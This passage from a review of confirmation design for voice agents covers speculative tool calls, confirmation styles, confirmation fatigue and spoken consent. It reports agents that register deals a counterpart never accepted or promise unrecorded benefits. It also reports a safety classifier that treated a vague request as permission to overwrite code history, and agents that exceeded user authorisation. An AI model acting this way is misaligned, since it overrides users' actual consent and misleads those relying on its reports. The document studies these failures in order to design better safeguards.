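Here *q* is the estimated probability that the user's request turns out to differ from the call, *C*ₛ is the cost of carrying out the outdated call, and *C*꜀ is the cost of cancelling. *g* is the amount of useful work already done, in seconds, and *b* is the cost of each second of delay. If an outdated booking costs 100 units, cancelling costs 5 and the work done is worth another 5, the system should cancel whenever *q* exceeds about 9.5%.

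Hu and Wang tested the rule with simulated tools on 1,200 synthetic recordings in which the speaker made a correction. A system that made a tool call as soon as two successive recognition results agreed carried out an outdated action in 50.00% of cases. The new system, which waited for three matching results and could also cancel calls, did so in 3.15%. Without active cancellation, the rate was 49.92%. Waiting for the speaker to finish lowered it to 0.58% but added five seconds of delay.

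The same system did much worse on two public sets of recordings, carrying out a wrong or outdated action in 57.00% of cases on one set and 54.65% on the other. Even waiting until the end led to such actions in 40.00% and 52.73% of cases, mostly because the software that turned speech into a tool call had misunderstood the final request. A confirmation question might fix such misunderstandings, which better timing can't.

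### Which actions can safely start early

Looking things up is the most obvious action to allow without asking. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, sort tools by hand into those that only read data and those that can change it. The agent can run read-only tools while the user is still talking. It can prepare calls to the others, but the software holds them until the user has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan. They call this the commit point, and compare it to the way a processor delays writing to memory until it has verified an instruction. Reaching the commit point establishes only that the request is complete, so the agent would still need to ask for permission before making a purchase.

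Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution*, applied a similar restriction to an assistant on an Android phone, which could start web searches early but couldn't touch alarms or calendars. The typical wait for a reply fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. They also tried 24 requests in which the speaker corrected themselves, changed the subject or took something back. The assistant made 21 early searches for these and used none of them. The unused searches added some network traffic but changed nothing in the user's data.

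Early lookups still carry some risk. In a test of another system that prepares answers while listening, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat Thinking*, found that 4.0% of recordings led to an answer based on wrong or outdated results, even though the tool calls were correct. In a purchase, an agent might look up the price of one bag, hear the user change the order to two, and then ask the user to confirm the old price. A search also sends the user's words to another company, and the user can't take them back by saying "never mind".

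An agent can reasonably begin lookups that reveal nothing sensitive, and small actions that are easy to reverse, such as changing the music, before the user finishes speaking. It can also fill a shopping basket or draft a message, as long as nobody else sees the result. It should wait for the end of the request, and then for the user's answer, before it pays, sends or unlocks anything. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction, and suggest testing agents by having the user change a condition late in a request and checking whether any outside action went through before the correction took effect.

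### What products and developer guides do

Some tools for building voice agents use confidence thresholds. AWS News' *Using transcription confidence scores to improve slot filling in Amazon Lex* (2024) summarises advice for Amazon's chatbot-building service and gives an example in which the chatbot automatically accepts any detail that scores above 0.9. If that score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.9 would be too low for Skantze's ATM, where accepting at 0.9 costs about three times as much as asking, though it may be sensible for a low-stakes detail such as a pizza topping.

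The type of action matters more in deciding whether it needs permission. In Amazon Lex, developers can turn on a yes-or-no question for each kind of request, and AWS's *IntentConfirmationSetting* suggests doing so for a pizza order but perhaps not for a question about facts. *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes a similar setting for each tool in Agent Development Kit. Amazon goes further with purchases through Alexa+, which handles the voice PIN, the choice of card and the purchase confirmation itself. Amazon forbids outside developers from building their own payment screens or PIN prompts.

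OpenAI gives developers the most detailed rules, in its guide to the voice model gpt-realtime-2:

| Type of action | Recommended default |
|---|---|
| Low-risk lookup | Act once the request and required details are clear |
| Lookup that needs an exact identifier, such as an order number | Confirm the identifier first |
| Communication such as a message | Draft or summarise it before sending |
| Account change | Confirm first |
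| Purchase, cancellation or payment | Confirm the amount, the target and the consequence |
| Irreversible or high-impact action | Confirm explicitly, and offer to escalate where appropriate |

The guide also warns against telling the model to "always ask for confirmation before doing anything", because the model would then ask before harmless lookups. The guide doesn't set a probability above which the agent can make a purchase without asking. This fits the expected-cost model quite well, since the upper limit for an expensive action is so close to 1 that a recogniser's score is unlikely to justify skipping the question. However, these rules treat a $3 purchase and a $3,000 purchase alike. A developer could set a spending limit below which the agent doesn't ask, and adjust it based on how easily the user can get a refund.

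OpenAI advises developers to have the model ask again whenever it is unsure of the exact words, but doesn't specify what score counts as "unsure". The model therefore has to estimate *p* itself, and it won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

A rule written into a model's instructions also depends on the model following it. For its newer GPT-Live system, OpenAI makes the developer's application responsible for permissions and confirmations, and *Prompting GPT-Live* states that the application should check them before executing an action. This is safer because ordinary software can block a payment regardless of what the voice model says. But the conversation and the actions then run separately, so if a user interrupts with "stop", the agent may fall silent while a booking continues, unless the developer has connected the two. The application must also use transcripts, which OpenAI warns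 may contain mistakes, to work out whether a "yes" answers its question.

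## Asking out loud: explicit, implicit and final confirmation

An agent can check the details of an order one at a time or all at once. For the dog food, it could ask an explicit question after each detail, such as "Do you want the fifteen-kilo bag?" and then "Do you want one bag?", and so on through the seller, address and card. It could confirm implicitly by including each detail in the next question, such as "How many fifteen-kilo bags would you like?" followed by "Should the one bag go to your home or your office?" Or it could collect all the details first and read them back in a final summary that ends with an explicit question, "Shall I place the order?", so that a single yes confirms everything.

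Asking about each detail separately takes the longest. A six-word question lasts about 2.4 seconds and the answer perhaps half a second, and then the agent needs time to respond. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) reports typical waits of about two seconds when the agent didn't have to use a tool. Checking five details this way would therefore add about 25 seconds, compared with about 16 for the full read-back in the first section.

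Implicit confirmation adds only a few words to each question, but it works only while there is another question to ask. After the last detail, the only question left is whether to place the order. If the agent instead said "Ordering one bag to your home" and went ahead, it would be treating the user's silence as permission to spend money.

### How people respond to a wrong question

*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) analysed 120 telephone conversations in which 20 people asked two Dutch systems for train times. One system mostly confirmed implicitly, and the other only explicitly. The analysis covered 443 confirmation questions, each paired with the caller's reply. A question counted as wrong if it contained a recognition error or a false assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

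| Confirmation question | Pairs | Reply contained "yes" or similar | Reply contained "no" or similar | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, correct | 211 | 92.8% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Explicit, wrong | 116 | 6.1% | 56.6% | 37.1% |
| Implicit, correct | 87 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Implicit, wrong | 29 | 0% | 15.4% | 84.6% |

Only a little over half of the replies to explicit confirmation questions that contained an error included a "no". Callers often gave the right detail instead. Even a "yes" could introduce a correction. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) gives the example "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel", in reply to a question about Amsterdam's central station. An agent that places an order as soon as it hears "yes" would miss this correction.

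The 15.4% for wrong implicit questions appears to be only four of 26 replies, since callers did not answer three of the 29 questions. Most callers tried to correct the mistake, but they needed about seven words on average, twice as many as after a wrong explicit question. One caller who wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver was asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller repeated the route and added a time, but the system's next question gave the destination as Utrecht. Two questions later, the system asked explicitly about Zutphen. The caller said "No", and the system started again.

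Of the spoken replies to wrong implicit questions, 92.3% contained a correction, whereas Skantze's users let most such errors stand. The two results aren't comparable, because Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 pairs from the analysis, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong result by accident or on purpose. The study therefore doesn't show how often people accept a mistake. If all 44 pairs had been accepted mistakes, the rate would have been 44 out of 189, or 23%. The real rate was lower, because in some of those pairs the system interrupted the caller or the caller asked about something else.

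In the study, users said "no" to only 57% of the explicit questions that contained an error. Treating every reply without a "yes" as a sign of an error caught 94% of them, and 88% of these warnings were correct. The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand, so a live recogniser would probably do worse. But a false warning adds only one more question, so before a purchase it makes sense to treat anything less than a clear "yes" as a "no".

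### When a summary works better

Which style of confirmation users prefer depends on whether anything has gone wrong. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system*, compared explicit, implicit and final confirmation in a system called CAMMIA. Users preferred a final summary when there were no errors, because it needed fewer turns, and explicit questions when there was one. The Zutphen call helps explain this. When a caller says "no" to a summary of five details, the agent cannot identify which are wrong, and the Dutch system discarded the details it had got right.

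The agent can't know in advance whether it will make a mistake, so Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions at the first sign of a problem. They cite Levow's finding that a recogniser had a 16% chance of error after a correct result but 44% after an error, probably because people over-articulate when they think the system has misheard them. For a purchase, the agent would still need a final summary. If the user rejects it, the agent should ask which detail is wrong and keep the others.

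Fewer questions also save time. In *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009), 48 people booked appointments through nine systems. Both older and younger users finished faster when the system avoided separate explicit confirmations and offered more options at once, and were no less successful. However, people who processed information more slowly were less likely to remember all the appointment details.

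A summary contains details the user gave, such as the quantity, and details the agent supplied, such as the price and seller. People may remember the agent's details less well. In *Explicit feedback from users attenuates memory biases in human-system dialogue*, Knutsen, Le Bigot and Ros had 52 French students phone what they believed was an automated restaurant finder, although a researcher was choosing its recorded replies. The students and the system took turns saying where restaurants were, for example "next to the town hall". In one group the listener replied "correct", and in the other the listener also repeated the location. Afterwards, the students circled the landmarks they remembered on a map.

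The odds of recognising a landmark were 1.6 times as high if the student, rather than the system, had introduced it. The gap was clear in the group that only said "correct" and not significant in the group that repeated locations. Knutsen and colleagues therefore recommend asking users to repeat important information. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because students who repeated the system's landmarks didn't recognise significantly more of them than students who hadn't. Also, the experiment tested memory after the call, whereas a shopper needs to notice a wrong price during it.

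### What should count as yes

A bare "yes" is good evidence of permission if the user says it after hearing the whole question. Other replies are harder to interpret.

People sometimes confirm a detail by repeating it. When an agent checks the size of a bag before buying it, the reply "fifteen kilos" can mean "yes, fifteen kilos", or it can be a correction if the agent said "fifty". The agent has to compare the reply with its question to tell which. Even if the two match, the user has confirmed only the size, and the agent still needs a separate answer about whether to buy the bag.

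In the Dutch calls, six of the nine silent replies followed a question that contained an error, although only a third of all the questions did. One caller asked to travel on Christmas Day, heard "What time do you want to travel on July 12?" and said nothing. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a good reason not to count silence as agreement to a payment.

"Uh-huh" and "mm-hmm" usually mean that someone is listening. When Ray and colleagues scored these murmurs separately from other sounds, xAI's model ignored them 93% of the time, Google's 85% and OpenAI's 2%. But xAI's model ignored only 21% of remarks the customer made to someone else, compared with 45% for Google's and 10% for OpenAI's. *Same Words, Different Actions* (2026), which tests how models interpret identical words in different contexts, treats murmurs and side remarks as separate problems. An assistant should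 keep talking through both, but it generally shouldn't record a side remark as something the user said to it.

Speech that overlaps the question can cause the most serious errors. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested three agents that negotiate freight prices with trucking companies. They built two from separate components, using the Pipecat and LiveKit frameworks, and built the third with OpenAI's GPT-Live. A program played recorded lines from a trucker, including an occasional "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was talking. The Pipecat agent registered a deal right after one of these remarks in three of 15 calls, the LiveKit agent in two of 15, and GPT-Live in none.

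In one of these calls, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen...", the recording played "Ok", and the agent registered an agreement at 16,500. This happened because the conversation log contained the agent's entire planned message, which ended by asking whether they had a deal, even though the agent had stopped after the first few words. The language model took "Ok" as the answer to that question, which the trucker had never heard.

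There were other false agreements too. In this test, the trucker hadn't accepted five of the 12 deals that Pipecat registered, seven of LiveKit's 13 and one of GPT-Live's 10. These are small numbers from one recorded speaker, with each system on its default settings, and the researchers didn't test the differences statistically. The results still show that a language model can treat a murmur as consent when its record of the conversation is wrong.

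Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not just the model's instructions, should check that the other person heard the full amount and accepted it with more than a murmur while the agent was speaking. This requires a log of the words the agent actually played. Both frameworks can also ignore interruptions below a minimum number of words, but they would then ignore a one-word "no". It would be better to accept "no" or "stop" at any time, but "yes" only after the question has finished.

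A strict rule about overlap will sometimes reject a genuine yes. In one of the simulated calls from Ray and colleagues, the agent asked "Is that the one?" and kept talking, so the customer's "Yeah, that's it" overlapped with the next sentence. The agent can avoid most of these cases by ending its turn with the question.

### Asking for more than a yes

An agent could require a phrase that is less common than "yes", such as "place the order", which background talk is less likely to include. This would help less with distracted users, who can say the phrase without having listened to the price, and it would not stop a child who wants to order a toy.

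Asking the user to repeat a detail is a stronger check, because they must have heard it to repeat it. Knutsen and colleagues describe a system that announces a flight time and asks the traveller to say it back. If the traveller gets it wrong, the system can correct a misunderstanding that an "OK" would have hidden. The best detail to ask for is one that the agent supplied and that would have serious consequences if wrong. For the dog food this is probably the price, and for a message it is the recipient. If the agent may have chosen the wrong product from a search, it should ask for the product name.

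For a single order, the prompt "To buy it, please say the price" and the answer "forty-two ninety-nine" take only about four seconds more than a yes. But the agent also has to recognise the price correctly. In the freight calls, the two agents built from separate components misheard about 13% of the amounts, and GPT-Live misheard 2.9%. At the higher rate, roughly one in eight users who said the price correctly would have to repeat it. The rate for shopping might be lower, since many of the errors involved long amounts or speakers correcting themselves.

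Few people would put up with this for a $3 purchase, and some won't want to say a price or a recipient's name aloud in front of other people. Knutsen and colleagues found no sign that repeating locations made the students like the system less, but the students were in no hurry and had nothing at stake. Repeating a detail seems most useful for large payments and for messages the user can't take back.

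### Wording the question

Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a current guide for designers of voice applications, recommends implicit confirmation when the system's confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. It recommends explicit confirmation before payments and actions that the application can't undo. It also advises checking related details together, since unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a conversation. The advice to group details fits the preference for summaries that Sagawa and colleagues found, and the limits on implicit confirmation fit the Dutch results.

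Nuance's example is less convincing. After a customer orders a peppermint latte, the application repeats the order and says, "Have I got that right? Please say 'yes' or 'no'." Asking for one of two words is sensible, given how many of the Dutch callers used neither. But because the instruction comes after the question, people may answer while the application is still talking. The question also checks only whether the application has understood the order, a fault it shares with the Portland Echo's question. It doesn't mention the price, and someone could agree that the description is right without agreeing to pay.

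OpenAI's advice to confirm the amount, the target and the consequence deals with this better. The retail rules that Ray and colleagues gave their agents are similar. Before cancelling, changing, returning or exchanging an order, the agent had to list the details and get an explicit yes. It could request an exchange only once per order, so it also had to remind the customer to confirm that they had mentioned every item, because a read-back alone can't reveal one they forgot.

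The details in the confirmation question should come from the tool call that the agent is about to make, not from the model's memory of the conversation. In 61 of 77 freight calls, GPT-Live offered the trucker at least one non-cash benefit that the software had no record of. The other two agents did this in 16 and 20 calls. An agent that can promise something that isn't in the record can also ask the user to confirm an action different from the one it is about to take.

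There is much less evidence about how well commercial agents follow such rules. Xu and colleagues describe an agent from the company Yuma that gets verbal confirmation before address changes, cancellations and refunds, but they note that the account comes from the vendor and isn't an independent test of whether the authorisations were accurate.

Following this advice, the agent might ask about the dog food, "One fifteen-kilo bag of chicken dog food from Hill Road Pets, to your home, for forty-two ninety-nine. Yes or no: shall I buy it?" The question takes about ten seconds to say, names the action and the price, and ends where the user should answer.

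## What repeated confirmation questions do to attention

Confirmation fatigue means that the more often an agent asks people to confirm, the less carefully they check before they say yes. If an agent confirms every order, someone who buys dog food every three weeks would hear the question about 17 times a year, and the right answer would nearly always be yes. When the agent eventually picks the wrong bag, the user may agree out of habit.

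### Annoyance, speed and missed errors

Repeated confirmation questions may affect users in three ways, which don't always occur together. Users may get annoyed, which researchers measure with rating scales. They may answer faster, which takes only a timer to measure. They may also stop noticing when a detail is wrong, which an experimenter has to measure by planting a wrong detail and counting how many people object.

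Only missed errors directly defeat the safeguard. They raise *y*, the chance of a mistaken yes in the cost formula for explicit confirmation. An annoyed customer can still catch a wrong price, but annoyance does indirect harm when users get so tired of the questions that they turn them off. A fast answer may just come from practice, since someone who has heard the same sentence 16 times knows where the price will come. In speech, though, a user who says "yes" before the agent reaches the price can't have checked it.

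None of the experiments discussed below directly tested how repetition affects whether people catch a voice agent's errors. The experiments on conversation measured annoyance in typed chats, and those that planted errors used screens. In a direct test, people would place a series of spoken orders, and the agent would read back one wrong price, on the second order for some people and on the twentieth for others. The difference in how many objected would be the effect of repetition.

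### Annoyance in conversation

Komatani, Ono and colleagues found in *User Impressions of System Questions to Acquire Lexical Knowledge during Dialogues* (2022) that repeating one type of question annoys users even when the content of the question is correct. Komatani and Nakano described such an experiment in *User Impressions of Questions to Acquire Lexical Knowledge* (2020). They had 104 online workers chat in Japanese with a program that asked about the food they mentioned. Some questions were explicit, such as "Is puttanesca Italian?" Others were implicit, such as the remark "Italian is perfect for a date", which the user could let pass or correct. After every three questions, the workers rated how annoying the program was on a seven-point scale, which produced 1,183 sets of ratings.

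The program chose each type of question at random, so it sometimes asked the same type three times in a row. Komatani and Nakano used all the sessions to predict how annoying three questions of each type would be, then compared the prediction with the ratings from sessions where the repetition happened. The scores are in standard deviations of each worker's own ratings, and higher scores mean more annoying.

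| Question asked three times | Predicted | Actual | Added by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, correct | −0.38 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Implicit, correct | −0.64 | −0.50 | +0.14 |
| Open ("What is puttanesca?") | −0.06 | 0.22 | +0.28 |
| Explicit, wrong | 0.24 | 0.71 | +0.47 |
| Implicit, wrong | 0.84 | 1.43 | +0.59 |

Of these question types, a correct explicit question is the closest to an ordinary purchase confirmation, and repeating it barely increased annoyance. Only about ten sessions per type had three such questions in a row, so each actual score has a standard error of roughly 0.3, and the increases for correct questions could easily be chance. Wrong questions annoyed people much more, whether or not the program repeated them.

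*Question Types for Knowledge Acquisition in LLM-based Dialogue Systems* (Komatani, Takeda and Nakano, 2026) found an even weaker effect in 273 sessions between people and a chatbot built on a language model. The type of question explained little of the variation in annoyance, and explicit questions were no more annoying than implicit ones. The program in the earlier experiment answered from templates, so some of the annoyance it caused may have come from stilted conversation.

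These results probably understate how annoying spoken questions are. People can read a typed question at a glance but have to sit through a spoken one. The programs were also asking for facts about food, not for permission to spend money, and nobody had to answer more than three questions before giving a rating.

### Missed changes on screens

Security researchers have studied the third effect for years, because computer users see so many warnings. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up box repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary box, the proportion who responded to the change was a third as high after many repetitions as after few. This study is very close to the missing voice experiment, except that it used a screen. But the task was artificial, and people may pay more attention when their own money is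 at stake.

The effect also appears over longer periods. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found in a three-week field experiment that people heeded permission warnings substantially less as the weeks went on. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found a sharp drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning. The brain scans are weaker evidence because people need less effort to recognise something they have already seen, which doesn't prove that they would miss an error.

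The most relevant study of AI agents comes from Anthropic, which was promoting an alternative to asking for permission. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

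That is another threefold drop, but most of the failures happened before repetition could have had much effect. If everyone had done as well as the testers did early in a session, 83% would have approved the dangerous command, compared with 86.4% in the whole study. Repetition within the session therefore accounts for only three or four percentage points. The testers may have already had the habit of approving from years of clicking through similar boxes, or they may not have understood what the command would do. They were also in a test environment, with no code of their own to protect.

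A household that buys something by voice twice a week gets far fewer than 50 requests in a session, so the three-week experiment is probably a better guide for smart speakers than the end of a long programming session.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, which may well be true, but the rate can't prove it.

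Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches about one of the harmful requests. A researcher can't tell these two users apart without knowing which requests were harmful.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent on a screen through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the extra ones, so they were clearly not approving everything by reflex. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome. In this group, 88% allowed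 a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling.

Claude Code's users also reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents for approval. The percentages don't show whether users read plans more carefully than single commands or whether plans more often contain something they want to change.

Users' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when rushed.

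Many users also avoid the questions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the cases. In 31, the agent had asked, but the request didn't show what the command would do to the user's files, so asking less often would not have helped.

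### Asking fewer questions

Commercial agents offer few ways to avoid this problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five of them and found that they rely heavily on asking the user, and that the only alternative is often an automated reviewer that the user has little or no control over.

An agent can ask for confirmation only when a mistake would do more than a set amount of harm. This works as well in speech as on a screen. The threefold drops in both experiments suggest that people will check more carefully if they have answered fewer questions before, although the 17% in Anthropic's test suggests that the improvement may be limited.

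For programming, Anthropic uses an automated classifier to pick out risky actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the paid testers. The testers had refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands it let through, which suggests that asking a person to review what the classifier allows would add little. The classifier and the testers tended to miss the same commands, much as a smart speaker and its manufacturer's servers tend to accept the same false wake words. People might do better if they saw only a few requests, but the experiment didn't test that.

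An earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's history. This is a bad sign for voice purchases, where people say many things that sound like agreement. Designers could reasonably use a classifier to determine when a voice agent needs to ask for confirmation, but they shouldn't rely on it to conclude that the user has already agreed.

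An agent can also ask less often if it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its mistakes from spreading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. The closest equivalent for a voice agent is a shopping basket or an unsent draft, but the agent still has to ask before it pays or sends anything.

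One summary for several actions also reduces the number of questions, and it can reveal problems that separate questions hide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside that action. Moving a hotel booking to Friday sounds fine until the user hears that the flight is still on Thursday. The evidence that people check summaries better is thin, mainly the 39% rejection rate for plans. A spoken summary also has to be short, so the limit is probably two or three related actions with a single total price.

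### Standing permissions

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this by having some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For another group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and asked about the rest.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
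|---|---|---|---|
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Compared with asking about every action, the standing rules cut the number of requests but blocked fewer of the extra actions, and the time they saved was within the margin of error. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the extra actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. It isn't clear why, but setting the rules may have made people feel that the agent was already under control.

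Yan didn't test spending limits, which might work better. With a rule such as "up to $50 a month on pet food from the usual shop", the user decides in advance instead of when the agent asks. This suits a voice agent well because the user can set the limit on a website, and the shop's software can enforce it without requiring anyone's attention during a conversation. But a limit only caps the loss. The agent no longer asks about purchases below it, so a false activation could place an order without even the weak protection of a question.

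### Changing the question

Varying the appearance of a warning slows the decline in attention. In the field experiment by Vance and colleagues, people who saw changing warnings still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the BYU Marriott School of Business' announcement of the study, reports a 20 percent improvement.

Those changes were visual, and it is uncertain whether varied wording would do the same for a listener. It might even make checking harder, because a listener who knows that the price always comes last can wait for it. Komatani and Nakano recommend varying the type of question, but their reason is to avoid irritating people. It may be more useful to mention what has changed since the last order, as in "your usual bag, but four dollars more than last time". This draws attention to the detail that most needs checking, but it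 only works if the agent knows about the change.

The best evidence is for making the user supply a detail. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried several designs that kept people from immediately dismissing a dialog box. These helped more people notice a change in the box's text. Some became less effective with repetition, but the two that forced people to interact with the changed text did not.

Having the user say the price aloud before a purchase is a close spoken equivalent, so this remedy should transfer to speech better than varied wording. But someone can repeat "fifty-two ninety-nine" without noticing that the bag usually costs ten dollars less. The agent could instead ask "Which size do you want?" before mentioning a size, and the software could compare the answer with the order. The user then has to say what they want rather than repeat what they just heard. This works for a size or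 a recipient, but not for a price that only the agent has looked up.

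## What a person must be told before a spoken yes counts as consent

Someone who orders dog food by voice and says the price aloud has heard the price, but they may not know who is selling the food or whether the order will repeat every month. Most research on informed consent by voice concerns personal data, while most of the relevant law concerns purchases. Both raise the question of how much a person needs to hear before answering.

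### Alexa's voice-forward consent

Outside developers build Alexa apps called skills. When a skill requests personal data, Alexa has traditionally sent the user to a phone app to switch on a permission. In 2021 Amazon introduced a way to grant permission aloud during the conversation, which its *Voice-Forward Consent API Reference* calls voice-forward consent.

Amazon's sample conversation uses an invented taxi skill, Ride Hailer. A user asks for a ride to the Space Needle, and the skill explains that it needs their name, current location and mobile number to find one. Alexa itself then asks whether to give Ride Hailer these details, and tells the user to answer "I approve" or "no". After the user approves, the skill offers a ride for fifteen dollars and books it when the user says "yes". The user therefore has to share their data before hearing the price, and sharing it requires a more deliberate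 phrase than agreeing to pay.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, argued that this process undermines informed consent. Alexa waits eight seconds for a reply before asking again. Silence doesn't count as agreement, but people get used to answering within that time and may do so before they have thought about the request. The timing of the request adds to the pressure, because the user has already opened the skill and named a destination. Refusing will probably end the conversation, so many people will agree rather than start again with another skill.

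Speech may also add social pressure. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) cites research in which people applied social habits to computers and shared information in return for information, even when they knew they were dealing with a machine.

The sample request takes around twenty seconds to deliver, yet it also omits the identity of the skill's developer and how long the developer will keep the data. Alexa relies on the skill to describe its purposes truthfully. When Seymour and colleagues wrote, users couldn't withdraw consent by voice, and the request didn't explain how to withdraw it in the app. Alexa also used the same voice for its own software and for skills, so a deceptive skill could imitate the official request without any audible difference.

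This is an argument from principles and earlier research, so it doesn't show how many users feel rushed or regret their answer. Removing the time limit, one of the proposed remedies, would keep the microphone open for longer and make it more likely to pick up somebody else's "yeah". It might be safer for the agent to close the microphone when the user says "wait" and continue when they next use the wake word.

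### What eight experts agreed on

The 2023 paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer structured questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous comments between rounds. The eight participants had backgrounds in universities, industry and the public sector. They included researchers on voice assistants, a data privacy consultant, an academic who specialises in technology regulation and a policy officer. None was a practising lawyer, though a senior legal scholar reviewed the paper.

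The experts rated 41 possible requirements for spoken consent on how relevant they were, how easily a platform could act on them and how usable they would be. Seymour and colleagues had drawn these from research papers, guidance on research ethics and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Seven scored highly on all three scales:

- The request explains how to withdraw consent.
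- It is clearly distinct from the skill's own speech, for example because it uses a different voice.
- The user has to make a clear affirmative statement.
- Voice commands can revoke the skill's access to personal data.
- The request mentions whether anyone will use the data to track the user, on the voice platform or elsewhere online.
- Every skill that uses spoken consent publishes a privacy policy.
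- The platform regularly checks that links to those policies still work.

The list is short partly because Seymour and colleagues chose a cut-off that fewer than a quarter of the statements would pass. It contains surprisingly little about the data itself. The experts agreed that users should hear about tracking and withdrawal, but they were divided on whether a spoken request should name the company responsible for the data, explain what the data would be used for, or say how long it would be stored.

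The GDPR is stricter on some of these points. For consent to be informed, a person must know at least who controls the data and why they want it. One expert thought users would get more from hearing who will have access. Another thought the company's details were more useful in writing, where someone could find them to make a complaint. Several pointed out that a spoken request with everything the law requires would be too long to use, and that a short request backed by a written policy was the realistic option.

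In other cases, the law doesn't require consent. The GDPR allows a taxi firm to use a passenger's location, for example, because the firm needs it to carry out the contract. If a skill asks "Do you give permission?" when it would use the data anyway, or can't work without it, it offers a choice the user doesn't have. Seymour and colleagues recommend that the skill tell the user which data it will use and how to stop, and ask for consent only to things the user can refuse and still get a ride, such as targeted advertising.

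The experts liked the idea of letting users set general rules, such as always sharing their location with transport skills, because users would then face fewer questions. But consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed, and a user who sets such a rule can't know which companies will ask for the data later or what they will use it for. General rules may therefore not produce valid consent in Europe, even though they are the most promising remedy for consent fatigue.

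### What users said they wanted

For *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Alexa users, about half of whom hadn't realised that skills, Alexa's voice add-ons, came from other companies. One learned during the interview that the "brown noise" she played at home came from a skill. Most participants were comfortable with spoken requests for non-sensitive information but preferred the Alexa app's permission system for anything sensitive. Most also wanted a warning before they gave out personal data, although some expected frequent warnings to become a hassle. One worried that Alexa might hear a "no" as a "yes".

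From these interviews and earlier research, Sabir and colleagues identified five design factors, each with two options:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Context | The skill needs the data for its task, or it doesn't |
| Control | The notice waits for permission, or only informs |
| Timing | Before the skill asks for the data, or after the user has answered |
| Modality | Speech only, or speech with a notification on the phone |
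| Voice | Alexa's usual voice, or a different one |

These options make 32 combinations. The researchers dropped 12 impractical ones, such as a notice that waits for permission after the user has already given the data, and built the other 20 for a to-do list skill. The skill asked for a phone number in one context, so that it could text reminders, and a home address in the other, to "complete the profile". The notices lasted around ten seconds and warned that the skill would request personal information and send it to the developers.

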